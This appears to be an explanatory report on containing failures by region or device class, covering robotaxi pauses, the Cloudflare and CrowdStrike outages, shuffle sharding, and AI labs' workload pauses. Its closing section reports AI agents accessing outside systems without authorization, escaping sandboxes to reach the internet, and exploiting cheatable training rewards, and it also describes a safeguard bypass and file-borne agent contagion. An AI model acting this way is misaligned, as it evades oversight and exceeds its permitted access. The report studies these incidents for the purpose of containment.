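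Suppose a car is half a mile from the edge of the area and can travel at 15 miles an hour. It needs two minutes to drive out, so it may leave four minutes after the official's message. If it also has to wait five minutes for remote confirmation at each of two dark junctions, it leaves after 14 minutes. A fire chief who assumed the area would be empty after two minutes would be wrong in both cases. Officials would need to see the cars' positions or have the company confirm when the last car had left.

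The directive in effect quarantines a region for driverless cars only. Ambulances and ordinary drivers may still enter, and robotaxis elsewhere in the city can keep working. It is quick to use because no one has to know whether the cars are faulty. But it depends on the manufacturer's command link to the cars. An operator who has already cut that link to contain an intruder can no longer tell the cars to leave, and a car that has stopped for safety reasons won't leave either. The operator should therefore get the cars out of an emergency area before cutting the link, if there is time.

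The rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. This addresses the hotline delays during the power cut, but the car still has to be moved after the call is answered. The California DMV also requires companies to give first responders access to a manual override, which may be quicker than waiting for a remote assistant when a car is blocking a fire engine.

The rules also require remote staff to meet qualification and training standards. These should improve the answers the cars receive, but would not alone have shortened December's queue, because its length also depended on how many people were on duty.

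### From suspending a company to restricting its cars

The 2026 rules also authorize the DMV, when public safety requires it, to limit a company's fleet size and restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Each restriction leaves some service running. A smaller fleet means fewer cars to recover if they all stop, and a lower speed limit gives the software more time to react.

In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October, the DMV suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing, and Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the United States. The DMV had also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. A full suspension makes more sense than a partial limit in that situation,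 because a regulator that can't rely on a company's account of a fault can't tell which part of the service is safe to leave running.

An earlier draft of the new rules required makers of driverless heavy trucks to list every route and local road they planned to use. The California DMV's replies to comments show that it dropped this requirement after commenters called it burdensome, particularly for growing fleets. It kept the underlying limit on heavy trucks, which generally may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless the road lies on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. The department justified the limit by citing the complexity of residential streets, school zones and city centres.

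Companies also objected to reporting every time a test driver turned the automated system off, even as a routine precaution. The department replaced this with reports of failures that prevent the system from driving reliably, arguing that the old figures gave little insight into safety. That should make the data easier to interpret, but it might leave out cases where a test driver turns the system off as a precaution at a badly marked roadworks site.

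In both cases the department asked for less information than it had originally wanted or previously collected. It told commenters that it would also use its powers after issuing a permit, such as the power to request details of an incident. Being able to restrict a fleet quickly is more important under this system, because some problems will only appear on the road.

### Floods, freeways and Waymo's pauses in 2026

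Waymo restricted its own service several times in 2026, each time limiting a different part of the fleet's work. The table compares these restrictions with the order California issued in November.

| Date | Problem | What stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Cars entered flooded streets | Service in Texas and Georgia | Service in other states |
| May | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami | Rides on city streets |
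| 11 November, by order of the DMV | Cars entered a construction zone, and one tried to pass a police traffic break | Driverless rides and tests on California freeways | City streets in California, and everything in other states |
| 11 November, by Waymo's choice | The same incidents | Commercial freeway rides in every US market that had them | City streets, and freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel |

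The flood pause was a quarantine by region, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The defect, however, affected a device class. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over a software problem that had led some of them to drive into standing water. Such a recall can be done through a software update, without returning the cars to a workshop.

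Pausing service in Texas and Georgia made sense as a quick response if the rain was there, because the defect does no harm on a dry street. But the pause may also have taken cars off dry roads in those states, and it would not have protected passengers in another city if a storm had arrived before the cars there were updated. A restriction based on weather would have matched the defect better, but it requires reliable information about which streets are flooding, which a company may not have on the first day.

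The scope of the freeway pause in May matched the defect more closely. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a weak source that appears to republish other outlets' reporting. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up when it entered a construction zone in May. CBS News also reported incidents in Arizona, so the problem was not confined to one region.

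In June Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars. According to the recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the cars could enter a construction zone at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both. The first cause is specific to freeways, so keeping the cars off freeways should have contained it. The software could also fail to recognize a construction zone on a city street, where lower speeds reduce the danger but don't remove it.

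The cars began returning to freeways in stages by region, starting in Phoenix on 29 July. On 5 November three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Several officers had to block the robotaxi with their vehicles before it stayed behind them, according to Freedom Bunker.

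The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the agency called the freeway operations an imminent hazard and noted that the problem had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), driverless car safety expert Philip Koopman welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before.

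### Whether a local order justified a national pause

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A spokesperson told Kelety that this pause took effect on the same day as the order (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The company said only that it wanted to evaluate its performance, in a statement to Engadget (*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

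The order itself was a weak reason for a national pause, since a state may act on local concerns that don't apply elsewhere. The defect was a better reason, because Waymo had treated the construction-zone problem as common to the fleet when it recalled every car in June, and the Arizona incidents showed that it could occur outside California. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests a fault in their shared software, although human drivers make such mistakes too.

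Both November incidents took place in the Bay Area, and Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A pause in the Bay Area would have been enough if the company had traced them to something local, such as an outdated map of the Burlingame closure, but it has not publicly given a local cause. The incidents also followed a fix that was supposed to prevent them, so Waymo had little reason to assume that its cars in other states were safe around roadworks.

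A national pause could make some trips less safe as well as cost money. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that were also true on freeways, passengers who switched to a human driver would face more danger on an ordinary trip. But Waymo's figure covers its driverless miles in general, so it doesn't establish how safe the cars are on freeways, let alone near road workers.

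The loss of service was moderate because the cars could still use city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. Some rides became longer or more expensive. Koopman thought airport trips would be affected most, because the trip to San Francisco's airport by surface streets is possible but unpleasant.

Leaving city streets open was harder to justify for the traffic-break incident than for the construction zones. Police also stop traffic on city streets, and a car that doesn't understand a patrol car's signals on a freeway may misunderstand them there too. Lower speeds give officers more time to react and make collisions less severe. Since nobody has shown that the fault is absent on city streets, keeping these rides running is justified only if the risk is acceptable at city speeds.

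The California ban has no end date. According to CBS News, the DMV will decide whether to reopen the freeways to Waymo's driverless cars after reviewing the company's evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo can gather some of that evidence in its tests with specialists at the wheel, who can take over if a car heads for traffic cones. It would need to test many kinds of closure, because a car that has learned to avoid the one at Burlingame may still misread a different one.

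## Faulty changes that reached every region at once

Baidu and Waymo brought robotaxis back one area at a time. Restarting by region limits the damage only while the regions are independent, and they are not if a company sends the same file to all of them within seconds. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, two companies that protect other organizations' computers, both caused widespread failures this way. Attacks did not cause these failures. In the first Cloudflare outage, the faulty file belonged to an AI component, a learned model that recognizes bots, but nobody had compromised the model.

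Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and carries roughly a fifth of the world's web traffic. Its data centres, in hundreds of cities, deliver pages from nearby and filter out attacks. Spreading traffic across separate data centres works well against hardware failures. When equipment failed in Dallas on 6 June 2026, some traffic through that data centre had errors for about 20 minutes while Cloudflare redirected most of it to other cities, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026).

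Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan the company published after its outages, explains that it released new software in stages but did not do the same for configuration, the settings that control how installed software behaves. New software went first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to increasing percentages of customers, and the system withdrew it automatically if error rates rose. A changed setting skipped these stages and reached 90 percent of servers within seconds, so all the data centres were in effect one region for configuration changes.

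### The bot classifier, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a program rather than a person. A feature file lists the traits the model uses. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network so that the model could keep up with attackers' changing tactics.

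*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* traces the outage to a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC (Prince, 2025). The change made a second set of tables visible to the query, which did not specify which set to use and so listed many features more than once. The file went from about 60 features to more than 200, so it must have more than tripled, though Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, describes it as having doubled. The software that read the file had room for only 200 features and no instructions for handling a longer list. It crashed, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website they wanted.

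Customers first saw errors at 11:28. Cloudflare was applying the permission change to its database gradually, so some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern, together with a coincidental outage of Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, made the engineers suspect an attack. The gradual database change did not contain the fault, since every bad file still went everywhere at once, and it made the fault harder to recognize.

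At 14:24 the engineers stopped the production of new files, and at 14:30 they sent out an older file that worked. Most traffic then recovered, and all services were back by 17:06.

The effect on customers depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy they used, not on their region. Cloudflare was replacing the proxy, the program that handles visitors' requests, and customers on the new version got errors. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. Customers on the old version who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. In quarantine terms, the proxy version defined the device class.

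The outage also made it harder for customers to route traffic around Cloudflare. The login page for Cloudflare's customer dashboard used Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool that checks whether a visitor is human. Turnstile failed too, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings. Some customers edited their DNS records to send visitors straight to their own servers. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, shows the social network X doing this at around 13:40. X became reachable again, but the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 milliseconds to 112. Customers who made this change also lost Cloudflare's bot protection until they switched back. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for them to ask afterwards, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

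### The kill switch, 5 December 2025

After the November outage, Prince promised "more global kill switches", controls that turn off a misbehaving feature everywhere. Seventeen days later, an existing kill switch triggered the next outage.

To protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, Cloudflare needed its firewall to examine more of each request. Engineers began raising the amount of data the firewall could hold from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and they released this change in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch. That command went through the global configuration system, which did not release changes in stages.

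The second change triggered the failure, according to the account Cloudflare (2025) published the same day. The kill switch made the proxy skip a rule that ran a further set of test rules. The old version of the proxy skipped it correctly, then looked for the results of the test rules, found none and returned an error to the visitor. The engineers had followed the standard procedure. They had used the kill switch several times before, but never on a rule of this type, and the mistake in the code had gone unnoticed for years.

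The command went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within about a minute. Engineers reversed it at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The outage affected customers who were on the old proxy and used one particular set of firewall rules. They accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. The new proxy handled the command without trouble. Customers on Cloudflare's China network were also unaffected, but the company doesn't explain why, so it is unclear whether a regional barrier protected them.

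### Testing and staging a quarantine command

A command to quarantine a component also changes the fleet, and it can break parts it did not target. Cloudflare's testing tool turned off as intended, but the software around it failed because it relied on a result that no longer arrived. A water company that sets its pump controllers to ignore a hijacked model could have the same problem if the control program crashes when the model's output is missing.

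To find such mistakes, an operator has to try the command on every software version in the fleet and on every kind of component it might need to stop. A successful drill on one model is weak evidence that the command will work on another, as Cloudflare discovered when it applied a proven command to a new type of rule.

The operator can also send the command in stages. In December, the delay would have done Cloudflare almost no harm, because the testing tool was harmless and could have stayed on for another hour. With a hijacked controller, each minute of delay may matter. Even then, a water company serving 41 cities could quarantine the model in one city, watch the pumps for two minutes, and then send the command to the other 40. If the command stopped the pumps, only one city would need repairs.

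A fast channel is still useful for undoing a faulty change. The reversal in December reached the whole network in about a minute because it went through the same fast channel as the mistake. An operator could reserve an instant channel for restoring settings that worked the day before, and send everything new in stages. Restoring old settings instantly is safer than sending new ones that way, though old settings can also fail if the software has changed in the meantime.

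### Cloudflare's repairs

In spring 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. The main fix is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says it now releases configuration changes this way "in most cases", which implies that there are still exceptions.

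Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Its Workers service, which runs customers' programs, has several independent copies. One serves only free customers and receives new versions first, so a harmful change should affect a small percentage of them before the system withdraws it. This is unfair to free customers, although they already received new software before others did.

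As a third repair, Cloudflare created backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services. The company protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage could lock out the engineers trying to end it, much as an isolated power plant can lose its login service. More than 200 employees practised emergency procedures on 7 April 2026.

One of the repairs caused an outage while the programme was still under way. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks to send it traffic for those addresses. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that engineers had automated the removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted there. The new program queried a database for the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion but left a value empty, so the database returned every customer's blocks and the program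 began deleting them all.

The program worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25 percent. At that rate, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours. Restoring the last blocks took until 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after the engineer stopped the program, because the deletions had left the blocks in different states and the planned system for returning to an earlier snapshot was not ready.

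Anyone who writes quarantine software could make the same mistake. If an operator leaves the region or model version blank, the software should select no devices, or ask again, rather than select the whole fleet. Cloudflare also planned a circuit breaker to halt changes that are happening too fast or too broadly. A fleet operator could similarly require a second person's approval for any command that covers more than a tenth of the devices.

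### Failing open, closed or to the last good state

Cloudflare also reviewed what each service should do when it receives a file it can't use. Cloudflare prefers that the service keep using the last working configuration, which is called failing stale. If there isn't one, the service can fail open, carrying on without the missing function, or fail closed, refusing requests. Under the new rules, the bot classifier would reject an oversized file and keep using the old one, and would let traffic through unscored only if it had no old file.

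The best choice depends on what the component protects. The first row of this table follows Cloudflare's example, and the other two are illustrations.

| AI component | Last good state | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot classifier for websites | May miss the newest bots | Bots get in along with everyone else | Nobody can reach the website |
| Fraud detector for card payments | May miss the newest frauds | The bank approves fraudulent payments | Customers can't pay |
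| Face recognition on a laboratory door | Someone dismissed this morning can still enter | Anyone can enter | Staff can't enter |

Failing closed is probably right for the laboratory, as long as people can still get out. A bank might mix the methods by approving small payments and refusing large ones.

The last good state is harder to identify after a compromise than after a fault. After a fault like November's, a file from an hour earlier is likely to be sound, but an attacker may have altered the configuration weeks before anyone noticed. In Poland, the attacker left traces at a wind or solar farm three weeks before destroying anything. An operator therefore needs to keep older versions and restore one that predates the first sign of intrusion.

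Staged release also protects less against attacks than against mistakes, because health measurements would not detect a hidden timer in a poisoned model, just as a short test would not detect one in an inverter.

### Evidence that the repairs work

Only Cloudflare has said that the repairs would have prevented the two outages, and there is little outside evidence. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), a November round-up of major outages, lists only one for Cloudflare that year, in February, before the company had finished the repairs. This is encouraging but proves little, because Prince called the November 2025 outage the worst since 2019, which means the company had gone six years without a failure of that size before it made these repairs.

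Smaller failures continued. One tracking service counted 76 Cloudflare outages across 49 components in 30 days, according to International Business Times' *Cloudflare Down?* (2026). On 3 September, Cloudflare denied having any significant disruption. Both could be true, since a network that contains its failures would still have many small ones. Not all of the failures were regional. Tech Times reports that a fault in some websites' security certificates came back in June, two days after Cloudflare had fixed it, and took about ten hours to fix again.

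### CrowdStrike, July 2024

An earlier failure at CrowdStrike was worse in one respect, because the affected machines could not simply receive a corrected file. The company sells Falcon, security software that runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent the Windows sensors a file of new rules for recognizing attacks, and computers that loaded the file crashed.

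According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the faulty file affected only Windows computers that had version 7.11 or later of the sensor, were online before the company withdrew the file at 05:27, and received it. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. The faulty rules were separate from the sensor's AI models.

The crash came from a mismatch between two parts of the sensor. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of this kind could refer to 21 inputs, while the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never tried to read it. When a new rule required a particular value, the sensor tried to read memory beyond the end of the list of 20 inputs. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the problem because the test rules also accepted any value for the 21st input.

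Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of them ran important services, and Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut customers' access to healthcare and banking. It affected computers on different continents because they took their rules from the same company. The time of day may have limited the damage a little. The file went out just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so more American office computers were probably switched off.

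CrowdStrike already released the sensor program itself in stages, and customers could keep chosen computers one or two versions behind. That precaution probably helped few of them, because the company sent rules to all supported versions at once and version 7.11 was almost five months old.

Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected computers that had not yet loaded it but did not restore those that had crashed. Staff had to apply the workaround by hand on each machine unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. About 99 percent of the Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days later. A device that runs an AI model should therefore receive its commands through a separate program that keeps working when the model crashes.

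Afterwards CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and extended staged release to its rules. New rules now go to a small test group first and then to larger and larger groups, with time to check for problems before each step. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) states that the company had finished adding these stages by 6 August. Customers can also choose where and when their computers receive new rules. An airline could update half the check-in desks at each airport a day later than the rest, so that a bad file would leave some desks working at every airport.

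### Urgent fixes and the cost of waiting

Both companies sent these files quickly because attackers constantly change their methods, and a computer without the latest rule is exposed to whatever that rule would have stopped. Staged release delays new rules for most computers, which might do more harm than an occasional bad file.

The December outage is a poor example for this argument because the change that caused it was not urgent. The urgent change, which protected customers from the React flaw, was already going out in stages. Cloudflare concluded in its repair plan that near-instant deployment is useful but "rarely necessary".

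A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and sends a fix to 1 percent of them immediately, to 10 percent after ten minutes, to 50 percent after twenty and to all of them after thirty. The average machine waits about 24 minutes. If attackers are breaking into five unfixed machines an hour, the delay lets them break into about two more.

If one fix in 1,000 disabled every machine that received it, sending fixes instantly would disable an average of ten machines per fix. With staged release, the company would notice the fault after the first 100 machines, which would reduce the average to 0.1. For each fix, staging would therefore prevent about ten machines from being disabled but let attackers compromise two. That is worthwhile unless a compromised machine is at least five times as bad as a disabled one. If attackers were breaking into 50 machines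 an hour, the delay would let them into 20, and the company should probably send the fix at once.

The figures are invented, but they show that the objection holds for flaws that attackers are already exploiting on a large scale. Even then, the company can avoid a blind global release by shortening the stages to two minutes each, fixing the most exposed machines first, or temporarily turning off the vulnerable function with a command it has already tested.

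### Shuffle sharding

Staged release limits the damage from an operator's harmful change, but a customer's request can also make a service fail. Suppose eight servers share the work for all customers, and one customer's request crashes any server that handles it. After each crash, the customer's computer resends the request, which reaches another server and crashes it too, until all eight are down.

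Operators can prevent this by sharding, which restricts each customer to a few servers. If the eight servers form four fixed pairs, the harmful customer can crash only one pair, which serves 25 percent of customers. *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, from Amazon Web Services, describes an improvement called shuffle sharding, in which pairs may overlap. One customer might use servers 1 and 4, and another servers 1 and 8. Eight servers give 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 different pairs. If the operator spreads customers evenly over them, only 1 in 28 customers, or about 3.6 percent, has the same two servers as the harmful customer.

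For 2,800 customers, including the harmful one, the result is:

| Arrangement | Lose both servers | Lose one server | Keep both servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed pairs | 700 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 28 overlapping pairs | 100 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

The advantage depends on customers being able to use either server and trying the second when the first doesn't answer. Without retries, the 1,200 customers in the middle column would lose about half their requests, which equals a complete loss of service for 600 customers. Adding the other 100 brings the total to 700, the same as for fixed pairs. The six remaining servers also need spare capacity, since each would handle about 29 percent more work.

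Two customers are less likely to share servers in a larger system. AWS assigns each customer of its Route 53 naming service to four of 2,048 virtual servers, and no two customers share more than two. Grafana Labs' *Configure shuffle sharding* describes a smaller system in which each customer uses four of 50 partitions. Two randomly chosen customers there have a 71 percent chance of sharing none. It also warns that the method can give some partitions more work than others.

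Shuffle sharding would not have prevented the Cloudflare or CrowdStrike failures, because a bad file sent to all eight servers disables every pair. The directory that records which customer uses which servers is another shared dependency. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that complex mapping can merely move the problem to the mapping service, and that dependencies between parts of a system reduce the benefit of separating them.

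Overlapping pairs could make a contagious compromise worse. For example, if the eight servers run copies of an AI agent, a compromised copy might plant instructions in a customer's files that compromise the next copy to read them. With fixed pairs, the instructions stay within two servers unless customers exchange files. If all 28 overlapping pairs are in use, every server shares customers with each of the other seven, so the instructions could reach the whole system in one step. An operator who fears contagion more than crashes should keep the pairs fixed, even though a single harmful customer can then cut off a quarter of the others.

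## How AI laboratories paused some workloads and kept others running

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had accessed outside systems without authorization during testing. The compromise came from the agents' own behaviour, not from an attacker taking them over. Both companies paused some of their work on AI models and continued the rest. Most of what is known about these pauses comes from the companies themselves.

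### The model version as a device class

Geography matters little for a hosted AI model, which customers reach over the internet. The company keeps identical copies in several data centres, and a server in one country may answer a request from another. The same version may serve a hospital, a bank and a games studio on different continents, so withdrawing a faulty version in one region would not protect customers elsewhere.

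The model version is therefore the natural device class. Region still matters when the problem is in one data centre, or when the company runs separate copies of the service around the model, as Cloudflare does with Workers.

Products with different names can belong to the same class, as the relabelled patient monitors did. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards would affect only that product, but a fault in the shared model would affect both.

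### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both products for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government was concerned about misuse by people, and nobody had reported that Fable 5 was acting on its own.

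CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both products for everyone. An operator can limit a quarantine to a group of users only if it can identify them. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer in Chicago.

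Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts everyone who could have used Fable 5, since the model had been available for only three days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that companies may have built such models into internal tools and autonomous agents. A person can pick another model from a menu, but a program that requests Fable 5 by name may fail until someone changes its settings.

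Customers had substitutes because all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. The company's tests found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, customers could still do this security work, but withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop others from finding the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing against the order. The tests also don't show how well the older models replaced Fable 5 for other work.

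The suspension lasted about 18 days. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic restored it there. A company that sells a model through several clouds needs a way to withdraw it from all of them.

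By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. This is narrower than withdrawal because it removes one function and supplies a substitute. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. It also says researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

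Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that the order gave no specific reasons and followed no transparent process. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The case supports part of Anthropic's complaint, because a classifier might have made the suspension unnecessary if the government had described the technique and allowed a few days for a fix. The technique would still have worked during those days.

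### OpenAI's first pause

After the July incident, OpenAI sorted its work by model, type of task and the tools the model could use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first paused inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) for its most advanced models in its research clusters, but only for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The research clusters were the region in this quarantine and the advanced models were the device class. Because of the limit on tools, the pause covered only part of the work in that region and device class.

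OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the paused workloads one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, often using tools, and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and test the new safeguards. The statement contains no mention of an interruption to the models customers were already using.

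On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of serious cyberattacks. It then set different rules for different levels of capability:

| Work | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The new monitoring system |
| Any inference with tools, using Astra | The same monitoring |
| Workloads involving Astra or specialized cyber models, and all other cyber work | The strictest isolation |

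Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI first moved research on safety and alignment (making a model behave as intended), which makes sense because a long pause in that research would delay the repairs.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It doesn't explain why the largest run resumed before some smaller ones. One possible reason is that each workload needs its own engineering work, and the largest run had priority.

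The monitoring allows more work to continue, but OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the inference it covers. A laboratory with 120 computers could then use 100 to run the model and 20 to monitor it, losing a sixth of its capacity. At that rate, 12 weeks of monitoring would lose as much capacity as stopping the same work for two weeks. Monitoring may still be the better choice if it lets researchers continue throughout.

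### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic publicly reported pausing less work. It paused outside organizations' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, reports that both had resumed. For its internal tests, the company had added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

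Outside evaluators had to commit to certain practices before continuing. By default, a test should run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access, and the evaluator should verify this each time. The instructions should state which targets are allowed. The evaluator should also check that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. Customers using models with normal safeguards did not have to change anything.

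Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, tools and rewards, so the company was dividing its training by what the model practised on. Most had resumed by the end of August, while some were waiting for human review and others for an improved classifier.

Anthropic had tried a broader version of this in April, before the incidents. It froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and given a new certificate before it could enter another training run. This restart condition was clear, but the company found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

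In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it withdrew this commitment in February. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, so it has a reason to prefer a narrow pause even when the evidence is unclear.

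### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached the public internet. OpenAI hasn't said whether this was the same run. The system for stopping the agent automatically failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Under rules OpenAI described in August, staff should pause the activity that triggered a highest-priority alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It isn't clear whether this alert had that priority.

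This time OpenAI chose a much wider scope, pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI explained that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. Other runs presumably relied on the same network controls, so stopping only one run would have left the others with controls that had just failed.

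OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. Less capable models and work without tools may have continued, depending on how the company applied its wording. Its account of the restart mentions only internal inference, which suggests that customers kept their access throughout.

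The pause probably had at least one exception. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says that the company's strongest models did the red-teaming. They escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. A complete pause would have prevented this test, but the test used the kind of model that had caused the problem.

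The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's count of 11 days starts on the day of the incident. Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after a disclosure on 25 September. If so, the wider pause lasted about six days.

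### Conditions for restarting

The next table compares the conditions for restarting and who decided they had been met. The entries for the companies' own pauses are based on what those companies have published.

| Pause | Condition for restarting | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest run, until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
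| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations | Evaluators adopt the new practices | Anthropic, with evaluators checking their own sandboxes |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | A new classifier, and manual review for some | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | The gap closed, and further red-teaming | OpenAI |
| Fable 5 | Security commitments to the US government | The US government |

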